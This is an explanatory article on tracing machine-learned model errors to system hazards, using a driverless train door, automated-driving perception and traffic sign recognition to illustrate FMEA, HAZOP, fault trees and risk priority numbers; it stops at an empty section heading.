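# Forward analysis of machine-learned model errors: from wrong prediction to hazard

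## What does it mean to analyse a model's errors forward?

Forward analysis is a way of looking for dangers in a technical system before anyone gets hurt. An engineer picks one component, supposes that it has gone wrong in a specific way, and works out how this would affect the rest of the system and the people around it. Backward analysis starts from an accident or a dangerous situation and works back to the events that could cause it. Safety engineers have used both since the mid-twentieth century, on missiles, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

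A machine-learned model is a newer kind of component, a function that a computer has fitted to data rather than one that a programmer wrote. Its output is called a prediction, whether that is a class, a number, an object marked in an image, a text or a proposed action. According to *Safety*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook on building software products with machine learning, engineers should ask of every model how its predictions may be wrong and what hazards may result. They should also ask similar questions of their assumptions about the surroundings, the sensors and the actuators, which are the parts, such as door motors, that act on the world.

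### The train door

Another chapter of the textbook, *Planning for Mistakes*, gives an example small enough to trace in full. A light railway runs without drivers, as London's Docklands Light Railway has since 1987. A model uses a camera image of the door to predict whether someone is standing in the doorway. If the model detects nobody, the door closes. The door also has a pressure sensor, which keeps it from trapping someone the model missed.

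Four easily confused terms describe what can happen at this door. An error is a difference between a prediction and the truth, as when a man stands in the doorway on Tuesday evening and the model predicts that the doorway is empty. A failure mode is a kind of error. This error belongs to the failure mode "person present, not detected", and the model's other failure mode is "person detected, nobody there". A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, and harm is the injury itself.

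In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard a little more strictly, as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic material is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows away from the town. They also warn against naming a component in a hazard. "Brake failure" is therefore a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and the same rule applies to "camera model misses passenger".

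The analyst partly chooses where the hazard begins. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, also analyses an automated train door. It defines the hazard as "Doors close on a person in the doorway" and includes being hit by a closing door among the accidents to prevent. A pressure sensor acts on contact, which is slightly too late to prevent that hazard. Kästner's chapter is concerned with a passenger trapped in the door, which the sensor does help prevent. The trapped passenger is the hazard in what follows.

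Suppose the model misses the man on Tuesday. The door starts to close, touches him, and stops. The model has made an error, but the train has trapped nobody. The door can also trap a passenger whom the model detected correctly, if an operator has used the manual override to switch off the door's safety systems.

### Forward from the camera, backward from the passenger

A forward analysis starts with an error, such as "person present, not detected", and traces its consequences. The door control receives a report that the doorway is empty and closes the door, which traps the passenger unless a working pressure sensor stops it. If the error is instead "person detected, nobody there", the door stays open, the train cannot leave, and the line runs late. For this second case, *Planning for Mistakes* suggests that a human operator, possibly a remote one, should be able to override the system.

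A false detection that only causes a delay in one design can be dangerous in another. Suppose the controller also reopens a closed door whenever the model detects someone in the doorway, which a designer might well consider a sensible precaution. A false detection between two stations would then open the door of a moving train. Thomas lists doors that open away from a platform as a separate hazard, and an engineer who started from trapped passengers would have had no reason to come across it. Forward analysis is good at finding such hazards because the analyst does not need to have them in mind beforehand.

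Backward analysis, as in Kästner's chapter, starts from the trapped passenger. Either the camera side and the pressure side have both failed, or an operator has overridden the safety systems. The camera side can fail because of a wrong prediction, a broken camera or bad light near the door. The pressure side can fail because of a faulty sensor or a crash of the software that reads it. These causes form six pairs, and the override is a seventh route to the hazard. The model's wrong prediction is part of two of the seven routes.

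The override is the shortest route to a trapped passenger because it needs no other failure. A forward analysis of the camera model would miss it, since the model may be working correctly at the time. Yet an override is also the forward analysis's remedy for phantom passengers. An operator who gets false alarms every day has a reason to use it every day, and one day someone may really be in the door. Together, the two analyses suggest a requirement that neither gives alone: an override for phantom passengers should bypass the camera model but leave the pressure sensor on.

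*Planning for Mistakes* describes backward search as suited to studying accidents and hardening a system against failures that engineers already anticipate, and forward search as suited to discovering new problems. Backward search cannot begin until someone has identified a hazard. Thomas points out that forward search makes analysts spend as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones. Engineers can alternate, using a forward pass to find a hazard and then a backward pass to find other ways it could arise.

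### Five methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the simplest forward method. The analyst starts with the components and their failure modes and produces a table with one row per failure mode. Each row records the effect on the system, the possible causes, the means of detection and the remedies, usually with a severity score. The US military introduced FMEA for weapons systems in 1949, NASA programmes including Apollo used it in the 1960s, and by the 1970s it had spread to civil aviation, car making and offshore oil exploration. According to Thomas, its main limitation is that it considers single failures and omits accidents that require several at once. An analyst who kept strictly to single failures would record "person present, not detected" as nearly harmless, because the analysis would assume that the pressure sensor works.

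In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a description of a design and applies guide words such as NO, MORE or LATE to each part or output to list deviations and their consequences. The method comes from the British chemical company ICI. *Trevor Kletz*, an article in The Chemical Engineer, traces it to "critical examination", a technique that ICI used on management decisions and that a production manager, Ken Gee, decided to try on the design of a new phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). Courses for outsiders began only in 1974, shortly after the disaster at the Flixborough chemical plant. Kletz, who wrote the first book on HAZOP, is sometimes wrongly credited with inventing it.

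Fault tree analysis is the standard backward method. The analyst starts with one undesired event, the top event, and breaks it down into contributing events, joined by AND where all of them must occur and by OR where one is enough. From the resulting diagram, the analyst derives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The seven routes to the trapped passenger are minimal cut sets, given that someone is in the doorway. Where failure rates are known, the analyst can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the top event. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 for the US Air Force, which wanted to know what combinations of failures could launch a Minuteman missile by accident.

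Event trees also work forward, but they start from one initiating event and follow it through a series of barriers in the order in which they should act. At each barrier the tree splits into success and failure, and each path ends in a final state of the system. For the door, the initiating event could be "person present, not detected" and the first barrier the pressure sensor. The method dates from WASH-1400, a 1974 study of nuclear power plant safety, whose analysts had first tried a complete fault tree and found it too large to be practical. Unlike FMEA, an event tree handles several failures in a row, but someone still has to think of the initiating event.

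System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is the youngest of the five and fits neither direction neatly. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives its four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that lead to them. A control action can be unsafe because a controller fails to give it, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. A command to close a door while someone stands in the doorway is an unsafe control action whatever the reason for it. Accidents in which no component failed motivated the method. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose sensitive landing-leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut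 down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### "What if it is wrong?" before "why is it wrong?"

Much safety work on machine-learned models tries to reduce their errors. Kästner does not object to that, but he wants engineers to start by treating the model as an unreliable component, whose predictions may each be wrong for reasons nobody knows in advance. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), the slides of a course at Carnegie Mellon University, summarises the idea as "ML model = unreliable component". The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, take a similar view of models that interpret camera images and other sensor data. Their *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that such perception systems "will never be perfect", and that the design of the system has to allow for it.

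This order of questions is practical because an engineer can work out the few consequences of an error from the design of the train alone, whereas the causes may be impossible to list. The model might miss a passenger because of low sun, an umbrella, a coat the colour of the door, or something no engineer will ever identify, but the door control receives the same report, "nobody there", in every case. *Planning for Mistakes* therefore recommends that a wrong prediction should normally be a basic event in a fault tree, meaning one that the analyst does not break down further.

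Accuracy figures are a poor substitute for forward analysis. Engineers can reason about steel axles with probabilities because whether one breaks is largely independent of whether another does, but a model in use will mostly give the same wrong answer to the same input every time. In Kästner's example, a train's obstacle detector is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users, so its error rate for them is close to 100 percent.

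A lower error rate also doesn't make an error less harmful when it occurs. *Safety* illustrates this with Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting high enough to burst the tank, even if the walls are thinner. The pressure sensor in the train door serves the same purpose as the valve.

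I think the weak point of the advice, if engineers take it too literally, lies in the second safeguard.

Two safeguards protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. A small hand might be both hard to see in the image and too light to trip the sensor, and an engineer who never asked why the model errs would not notice that the two failures share a cause. Thomas gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had at first assumed that its primary and backup O-ring seals were independent, but cold affected both, and both failed. Engineers therefore still have to ask why the model errs, at least for the errors that the forward analysis has shown to matter.

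The National Academies would go further and redesign machine-learned components until they maintain a verified level of accuracy across all the conditions in which they are meant to operate. *Safety* says models are unlikely to become so reliable that nobody has to worry about their errors. The two positions are compatible for the train door, because a better model would make the door depend on its pressure sensor less often, but the door would still need the sensor.

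None of the five methods can guarantee a complete list of hazards or causes. Thomas reproduces part of a fault tree for a real aircraft collision avoidance system. The analysts had included the cases where no conflict alert appears and where the air traffic controller takes the alert for a false alarm, but had left out the case where the controller does not notice the alert. According to Thomas, analysts find the causes in their heads, and the tree only documents the result. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA has found everything the older methods found, and more. They are advocates of STPA, however, and it may still miss something even if it finds more than the other methods.

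## In what ways can a prediction be wrong?

The camera model at the train door outputs yes or no, and anyone on the platform could check the answer. Other predictions are harder to call right or wrong. If a model estimates that an obstacle is 4.98 metres away when it is 5 metres away, the number is wrong, but no engineer would list it as a failure mode. The analyst must first decide what to compare a prediction with.

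### Wrong compared with what?

ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics of cars, defines an error as a discrepancy between a value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), which of these three applies depends on the model's job. Engineers can compare an obstacle detector's output with ground truth, meaning what was actually on the road. A model that forecasts where other vehicles will go has no ground truth when it answers, because several futures are possible, but it might err by ruling out a turn that another driver could plausibly make. For a model that plans the car's own actions, engineers can only judge how good the plan is, or how far it departs from the policy they wanted.

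A perception model can't match the ground truth exactly. Sensors have limited resolution, and a vehicle's picture of the road is always slightly out of date because software takes time to process their signals. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) therefore treats only "significant" differences as hazardous. Whether a difference is significant depends on the situation. According to *The missing link* (2021), failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close and harmless when it is far away, so an analyst might list "vehicle missed within 20 metres" instead of "vehicle missed".

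*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) separately compares an output with the true or optimal value, the requirement, and a safety threshold that engineers derive from the state of the whole system. Suppose a lane-keeping model estimates the distance from a car to the line at the edge of its lane, and the true distance is 100 cm. The engineers call an estimate accurate if it is within 5 cm, the requirement allows an error of 20 cm either way, and the car may leave its lane if the model overestimates the distance by more than 10 cm.

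| Estimate | True value | Requirement | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 cm | accurate | met | safe |
| 85 cm | inaccurate | met | safe |
| 70 cm | inaccurate | failed | safe |
| 115 cm | inaccurate | met | unsafe |
| 130 cm | inaccurate | failed | unsafe |

The estimate of 70 cm fails the requirement but endangers nobody, because the car just keeps further from the line than it has to. For the estimate of 115 cm, whoever wrote a requirement looser than the safety threshold is at least partly at fault. An accurate output can also be unsafe. If roadworks narrow the lane and the threshold shrinks to 2 cm, the estimate of 103 cm becomes unsafe even though the model is as accurate as before.

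Smith and his co-authors define a hazard contribution mode as a way a model's output can lead to a hazardous state of the system. They sort these modes into four groups by whether the output is accurate and whether the model is performing as its developers expected from their tests.

Their example of an expected and accurate output is a lane-keeping model on a road where the lane markings have changed. The old markings have been removed but are still visible, and the training data included none like them. The model finds an old line and measures the distance to it correctly, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. The unexpected and accurate case is an unmanned aircraft whose collision-avoidance model learned by trial and reward. Banking left to avoid a collision is a legitimate action that earned the highest reward in training, but when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the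 air require both to bank right. The human pilot of the other aircraft does so, the unmanned aircraft banks left, and they turn towards the same side.

The remaining two modes involve inaccurate outputs. Sensor errors that the developers did not allow for can make a lane line seem further away than it is, which counts as expected performance with error. A model with good average detection figures may miss a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, which is unexpected.

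It is useful to separate the "accurate" cases from ordinary errors because a test whose labels or rewards had the same omission would show no error in either model. These cases could also be called ordinary errors. An engineer who had defined the task as finding the valid lane markings would say that the model found the wrong ones, and the aircraft's action was optimal only under a reward that ignored the rules of the air.

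Unlike a failure mode, which may be harmless, a hazard contribution mode always contributes to a hazard, and it may involve an output that has not failed. Smith and colleagues therefore want engineers to use hazard contribution modes alongside FMEA. They don't claim that their account is complete.

Once a system is in use, the true value is usually unavailable. As a substitute, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes comparing the obstacles that two modules report in the area both their sensors cover. If the numbers of obstacles differ, one module has reported an obstacle that does not exist or the other has missed one, but the comparison does not show which.

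### Failure modes by type of output

A classifier picks one of K classes. Each true class can be mistaken for any of the other K − 1, so there are K(K − 1) possible confusions. That makes two for two classes, as at the train door, 90 for ten, and 9,900 for a hundred. The direction matters, because a car that reads a speed limit of 20 as 70 may speed, while one that reads 70 as 20 will drive too slowly. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, contrast the first error with reading a school crossing sign as a cycle crossing sign, which they consider generally less dangerous because both signs warn the driver. The formula omits signs of a kind that the model never learned. A model with ten classes may assign such a sign to any of them, which adds ten possible errors to the 90.

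An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and assigns it a class. *TIDE* (2020) introduced a toolbox that sorts detection errors into six types. The detector can miss an object, report one where there is only background, give an object the wrong class, put the box in the wrong place, get both class and place wrong, or report the same object twice.

To tell which type of error has occurred, we need to measure how well two boxes match. The usual measure is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, 2026) treats a box of the right class as correctly placed at 0.50 or above, misplaced from 0.10 to 0.50, and background below 0.10.

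If an object's true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to one side, their shared area divided by their combined area is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67, and the detection counts as correct. At 50 pixels, the ratio falls to 0.33 and the object counts as misplaced. At 90 pixels, it falls to 0.05, so the prediction counts as an invented object and the real object counts as missed because no box matches it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) also warns that a large position error can look like a false detection and a miss at the same time. An analyst who treated these as separate failures would count one mistake twice.

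The six types describe the output but give little information about what caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE classifies as misplacements came mainly from the part of the detector that assigns classes. This hardly matters for forward analysis, but without knowing it, an engineer who wanted fewer misplaced boxes might work on the wrong part of the model.

Which type of error matters most depends on the use. In tumour detection, an example from TIDE, finding the tumour is essential, but a doctor can correct its exact position by hand. A car steering around an obstacle also needs the obstacle's correct position.

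Researchers in automated driving have extended the list. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds wrong orientation, size, velocity and traffic-light state, as well as errors in the car's estimated position on the map. It also separates missed and invented obstacles in the car's path from those outside it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes late detections, drifting positions, and blind regions, where the system fails to observe a whole area, perhaps because of where the sensor is mounted, and can miss everyone in it at once.

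A numerical estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead, can be biased, noisy or stuck. A biased estimate is always off in the same direction, say 2 metres too long. A noisy estimate scatters around the true value. Averaging several readings reduces noise but not bias. A stuck estimate keeps repeating a value that was once correct. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second and the estimate sticks at 40 metres for two seconds, the obstacle is by then 20 metres away. A check for implausible values would miss this error, since 40 metres is a plausible distance.

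Many models also give a confidence score, for example 93 percent that an object is a pedestrian. If the scores are well calibrated, about 93 out of 100 such predictions are right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident. Molloy and McDermid report that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in their training data. Underconfidence can be just as harmful. If the system ignores detections below 50 percent, it will discard the detection of a real pedestrian that the model scored at 40 percent, and the rest of the system will respond as if the model had missed the pedestrian.

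### One wrong frame or fourteen

Most cameras deliver many images a second, but a list of single-image errors leaves out how long an error lasts. In an example from Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a car that fails to detect an obstacle in one frame may briefly stop braking and then compensate by braking harder. If it keeps missing the obstacle, eventually no amount of braking will be enough to avoid hitting it.

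*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) quantifies such a case, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. A tracker, software that keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next, sits between the detector and the rest of the system. The tracker drops the vehicle after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds.

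Now suppose that one successful detection resets the tracker's count. The detector could then miss the vehicle eight times, detect it once and miss it eight more times without the tracker losing it. Sixteen misses in seventeen frames would do no harm, while fourteen in a row would cause a crash. A miss rate would rank the two cases wrongly, because the harmless sequence contains more misses. Other designs need a different description, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima also consider a pattern defined by the total time for which the detector misses an obstacle, whether in one stretch or several. By that measure, the sixteen misses would be worse. A later part of the analysis can calculate which sequences are dangerous, but the analyst has to include duration in the failure modes from the start.

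Flickering errors come and go. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* experiments with persistent failures, which last for the whole 20-second scenario, and intermittent ones, which appear with a probability of 0.25 and last at least a second. A class label can also flicker. Software often uses an object's class to forecast its path, so the forecast may change each time the label switches between "cyclist" and "vehicle". Molloy and McDermid note that wrong forecasts due to misclassification were among the factors in the US investigation of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

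A prediction can be wrong because it arrives too late, even if its content is correct. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) counts excessive computation time as an error of the neural network, alongside misses and unreliable confidence scores. If the network correctly detects a pedestrian but reports it two seconds late, the detection may be no more useful than a miss.

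### Guide words at the train door

Lists of errors by output type contain errors that someone has already seen. HAZOP guide words are meant to prompt analysts to think of others. *Planning for Mistakes* gives eleven common guide words with their standard meanings, and an analyst can apply each one to the answer that the camera model sends to the door control.

| Guide word | Standard meaning | The door detector's answer |
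|---|---|---|
| NO | complete negation of the design intent | No answer arrives, and the door control has to wait or act on the previous one. |
| MORE | quantitative increase | Makes no sense, because a yes-or-no answer has no quantity. |
| LESS | quantitative decrease | Makes no sense, for the same reason. |
| AS WELL AS | qualitative increase | Both "someone" and "nobody" arrive for one image, perhaps because an old copy of the program is still running. |
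| PART OF | qualitative decrease | The answer covers only part of the doorway and leaves out a small child near the floor. |
| REVERSE | logical opposite | "Nobody" when someone is there, or "someone" when nobody is. |
| OTHER THAN | complete substitution | The answer is correct but belongs to a different door. |
| EARLY | relative to clock time | "Nobody" is true when the model sends it, but a passenger steps in before the door closes. |
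| LATE | relative to clock time | "Someone" arrives when the door is already closing. |
| BEFORE | relative to order | The answer for a newer image arrives before the answer for an older one, which then replaces it. |
| AFTER | relative to order | Adds nothing, because it describes the same mix-up from the side of the older image. |

Both failure modes from the original FMEA of the door are in one row, REVERSE, because the only wrong value for a yes-or-no output is the opposite one. *Planning for Mistakes* raises the question of what the reverse of detecting an obstacle might be, and the question has no obvious answer for a detector that outputs a list of objects. OTHER THAN may be the most valuable row, since a test of the model would never reveal that a correct answer was sent to the wrong door.

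The empty rows are worth keeping, along with the reasons they are empty. If the railway later installs a model that counts the people in the doorway, MORE and LESS will apply, and whoever updates the analysis can see why a colleague skipped them.

Eleven guide words are manageable for one output, but a system with 50 outputs would have 550 combinations to check. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists this combinatorial explosion as a weakness of the method, along with the lack of a systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. Molloy and McDermid describe a shorter set for a first look at a whole vehicle, consisting of OMISSION, COMMISSION and INCORRECT. It is quicker to use, but an analyst prompted only by INCORRECT might well stop at "nobody" and "someone" and never think of the wrong door.

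### Guide words for the making of a model

Analysts can also apply guide words to the work that goes into a model. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) do this on three levels in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The system level covers users, hardware and data flow, much as an ordinary HAZOP would. The lifecycle level covers the steps of producing and installing the model, such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing training settings. The inner level covers the parts of the neural network. The analysts examine each layer separately in networks of up to five layers, and group layers into blocks by function in larger ones.

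Some of the old guide words needed new meanings. In a chemical plant MORE and LESS might refer to the volume of an additive, and here they refer to the amount of data. PART OF now means an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and co-authors also added five guide words:

- WRONG, for a wrong setting or data value
- INVALID, for a value or data flow that is invalid, possibly because it conflicts with another component
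- INCOMPLETE, for an incomplete data value
- PERTURBED, for data that an outside attacker has altered
- INCAPABLE, for data that nobody can label

Their case study is an underwater robot that must find a dock and steer into it. Its cameras feed a detection model, the system works out the dock's location from the model's output, and a planner chooses the path. At the system level, the analysts applied NO to the data flow from the camera to the model. Without data, the robot takes no action, so the current pushes it about and it may drift into an unsafe area. The analysts call this an "erratic trajectory". One of their remedies is a second guidance system that uses sound.

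At the lifecycle level, they combined WRONG with labelling. People mislabel images, which makes the model less accurate. The remedies include checking the labels and setting a minimum reliability for the objects that matter most. At the inner level, they applied WRONG to feature extraction and identified unsuitable training settings.

Qi and co-authors call what they find on the lower two levels latent hazards. A mislabelled photograph of a dock, for example, becomes dangerous only after someone has trained a model on it and put the model in control of a robot. Under the *STPA Handbook*'s definitions, a latent hazard would be a cause of a hazard, so analysis at the lower levels largely explains why a model errs, and analysis at the system level covers the consequences.

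Connecting the levels is the hardest part, and Qi and colleagues have only a partial solution. They suggest looking for a causal link wherever the same guide word occurs on two levels, as "no" does in "no localisation" and "no action". They admit that choosing guide words is quite subjective and that the procedure works only when experts happen to use the same word for related problems. They also sketch a network of probabilities to link causes, threats and remedies, but its numbers are illustrative.

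The new guide words overlap with each other and with the old ones. INCOMPLETE is close to the redefined PART OF, and one row of the published tables goes from "wrong setting" to "inappropriate hyperparameter", which means the same thing. The case study doesn't compare its results with those of a team that used only the standard words. Its clearest gain comes from including labelling and data collection in the analysis, and a team might have found the mislabelled images there with the standard word OTHER THAN.

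### Shortening the list

An analyst who has collected several hundred errors can shorten the list by grouping those with the same consequence. At the train door, three groups are enough for most purposes. The door control may treat an occupied doorway as empty, treat an empty doorway as occupied, or have no usable answer in time. The missed child, the answer from another door and the outdated "nobody" all belong to the first group.

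For cars, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) similarly puts missed objects in the same class as objects that are closer or slower than the system reports, because in each case the system may mistake a dangerous situation for a safe one. This grouping works for a car ahead in the same lane. But a car approaching from the side is dangerous when it is faster than reported, so "slower than reported" would belong in the other class.

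Gao and colleagues assigned every possible confusion between traffic signs a severity of 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means no safety risk and 2 means a possible serious accident. In their example of five signs, eight of the 20 confusions are level 0, six are level 1 and six are level 2. Counting errors by severity can reveal differences that accuracy doesn't measure. Of several ways to combine three models, the most accurate was right on 98.50 percent of images and made 42 level-1 errors and 13 level-2 errors. A method that was right on 98.40 percent made 24 level-1 errors and 11 level-2 errors, which is substantially fewer at level 1 but only slightly fewer at level 2.

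Yet the same example puts misreading "stop" as "go right" at level 0. A car that turns right at a stop sign without stopping could hit someone. Level-0 errors do not lower the safety score, so a model that misread every stop sign this way and made no other mistakes would score 100 percent. In a second table, for a different collection of signs, Gao and co-authors rate misreading "stop" as "front or right" at level 1. They may have had reasons for the difference, but a reader who saw only the totals for each level would not notice it.

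Sometimes few categories can be merged. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) looked for legal categories that a car could safely merge by always assuming the more cautious one. It found only four candidates and rejected two of them, because a car that misclassified a motorway or a built-up area would badly misjudge the permitted speed.

Grouping errors can also hide who is at risk. "Person present, not detected" is one failure mode with one consequence, but it covers both a model that misses one passenger in ten thousand at random and the earlier example of a model that misses nearly every wheelchair user.

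Errors with the same consequence may also need different remedies. If the door control closes the door whenever it receives no answer, a missing answer and a false "nobody" both trap the passenger. A timer that keeps the door open until a fresh answer arrives would protect the passenger from a missing answer but not from a false "nobody", which arrives on time and looks like a true one.

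## How is a wrong prediction traced to a hazard?

An FMEA traces an error across the columns of a table. The table below, for the camera model at the train door, splits the effects into separate columns for the model's answer, the train's behaviour and the harm. It also adds a column for existing safeguards and omits the causes. We assume that the door closes when the model's answer is "nobody" and that the train cannot leave with a door open.

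| Failure mode | Immediate effect | Effect on the train | Harm | Existing safeguard | Means of detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person present, not detected | Door control receives "nobody" | Door closes on a passenger | A bump, or a trapped passenger if the pressure sensor fails | Pressure sensor | Sensor trips after the model reported "nobody" | Light barrier across the doorway |
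| Nobody there, person detected | Door control receives "someone" | Door stays open and the train waits | Delay | Operator's override | Door stays open unusually long | Override that bypasses only the camera |
| Person detected late | "Someone" arrives after the door has started to close | Door may hit the passenger before it reopens | As for a missed person | Pressure sensor | Compare the time of the image with the time of the answer | Reject old answers and accept "someone" while the door is closing |
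| Output frozen at "nobody" | Every image gets the same answer | Door may close on a passenger at any stop | As for a missed person, but repeatedly | Pressure sensor | Image number in the answer stops changing | Keep the door open without a fresh answer |
| Output frozen at "someone" | Every image gets the same answer | Door never closes | Long delay | Operator's override | Image number in the answer stops changing | Restart the model and call an operator |

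The harm from a missed person depends on whether the pressure sensor works, so the analyst should record both outcomes. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, leave existing checks out of the first pass so that they don't bias the assessment. The pressure sensor is also the main way to detect the model's misses, so if it breaks and stops tripping, the log will show fewer misses and the model will seem to have improved.

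For the late detection, suppose the door takes three seconds to close and the answer arrives two seconds late. A passenger steps in just as the door starts to move. The door is two-thirds closed by the time the door control receives "someone". If the door control ignores new answers once the door is moving, the late detection has the same effect as a miss.

A frozen "nobody" answer looks plausible at a quiet station, so the table uses an image number to detect it. The number has to come from the image the model processed, because if another program numbers the answers as it sends them on, a frozen answer will look new.

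### The same error in different designs

These consequences depend on how the railway uses the model as well as on the model itself. Suppose the railway uses the same model only to highlight passengers near the doors in an operator's camera feed, and the operator closes the doors. A passenger the model misses is still visible on the screen, but without a highlight. If the model only decides when to play a "stand clear" announcement, a miss means one announcement doesn't play. The model's error rate could be the same in all three designs, but the error causes the door to close only in the first.

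For cars, *MTBF Model for AVs* defines a perception error as relevant to safety if it makes the car's planning software reach a different decision about safety. A false obstacle in the car's own lane could make the car brake, while one in a neighbouring lane may change nothing. A new version of the planning software can therefore make an old error dangerous even if the model has not changed, so the analyst has to trace the affected rows again.

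In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki compares the actions that are safe in the true situation with those that would be safe in the perceived one. If the two sets are the same, the error doesn't affect safety. When someone is in the doorway, the only safe action is to keep the door open, but when nobody is there, closing it is also safe. Missing a person therefore makes closing the door look safe when it isn't, while detecting a person who isn't there rules out closing it and causes a delay. The analyst doesn't need to know which action the software would choose, so the test also flags errors after which the software would happen to act safely.

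Whether an error is hazardous depends on the situation as much as on the system's design, so *The missing link* describes a hazardous misperception as a pair of a driving scenario and a pattern of errors within it. In its example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the car fails to detect an approaching vehicle for several frames, or misjudges its position or speed, it may start the turn when the other driver can no longer stop.

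### Ranking the rows

A real system can have hundreds of rows, so engineers need to decide which to deal with first. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the traditional procedure. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and detection, and multiply the scores into a risk priority number. On the detection scale, a failure that is very likely to go unnoticed must score 10, and Mercolli and colleagues accordingly call this score "lack of detectability". Rismani and colleagues describe the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, but this would rank an easily detected failure above a hidden one.

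Here are two rows from the train door with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person present, not detected | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Nobody there, person detected | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Both failures score 100, although the first can kill someone and the second makes a train late. A failure with no effect would also score 100 if it happened constantly and nobody could detect it (1 × 10 × 10).

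The underlying problem is that the scores are ordinal. They put failures in order, but a severity of 10 is not two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4. The analysts could equally have scored a delay as 5, still far below the score for a death. The phantom passenger would then score 125 and rank above the missed passenger, even though the train had not changed.

Mercolli and colleagues question whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful. They also point out that the scores are subjective, because reliable data is often missing, and that the resulting risk priority numbers are unevenly distributed. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be products of three such scores, and none of them lies between 900 and 1,000. The gap between two risk priority numbers therefore doesn't reliably show how much the risks differ.

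The occurrence scale causes a further problem for machine-learned models. The scale that Mercolli and colleagues use runs from failures in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases to failures in more than 5 percent, which count as inevitable. A model that is wrong 6 percent of the time would get the same top rating as one that is wrong 40 percent of the time.

The paper's example is a hospital where a model marks possible tumours on scans and a doctor interprets the result. It scores a hardware failure at 5, an unsuitable input at 30 and an unreliable model at 240 (3 × 8 × 10), and warns against using these values for a real hospital. The 240 includes the worst score for detection, which assumes that nobody notices the error. But a wrong prescription requires both a faulty output and a doctor who fails to recognise it, so the team can lower the detection score in a second pass. A change from 10 to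 2, for example, would reduce the total from 240 to 48. The model would be just as unreliable, so the improvement would depend entirely on doctors noticing its mistakes.

In 2019 two car industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Analysts still give the three scores, but look up the combination in a table that weights severity most, then occurrence, then detection. As *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* notes, the handbook bases the analysis on what each part of a system is intended to do. The camera model's intended function would be to report whether anyone is in the doorway.

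In the handbook's table, the missed passenger (10, 2, 5) gets a medium priority and the phantom passenger (4, 5, 5) a low one. This breaks the tie by correctly ranking the deadly failure higher, but its priority is still not high. It would be high with a detection score of 7 and low with a score of 4, so a team that is too optimistic about its tests can still give a deadly failure a low priority. At high priority, the team must improve its controls or justify in writing why the existing ones are adequate. At medium priority it should do so, and at low priority it could.

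"Detection" also has two meanings. A test may catch the failure before the railway opens, or the train may detect it in service. The handbook has a supplementary method for the second case, called FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response). VDA (2025) lists it separately from ordinary FMEA in a guide to choosing risk analysis methods. Detection in service is usually more important for a model that will certainly make some errors in service.

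### Ranking confusions by what the car does

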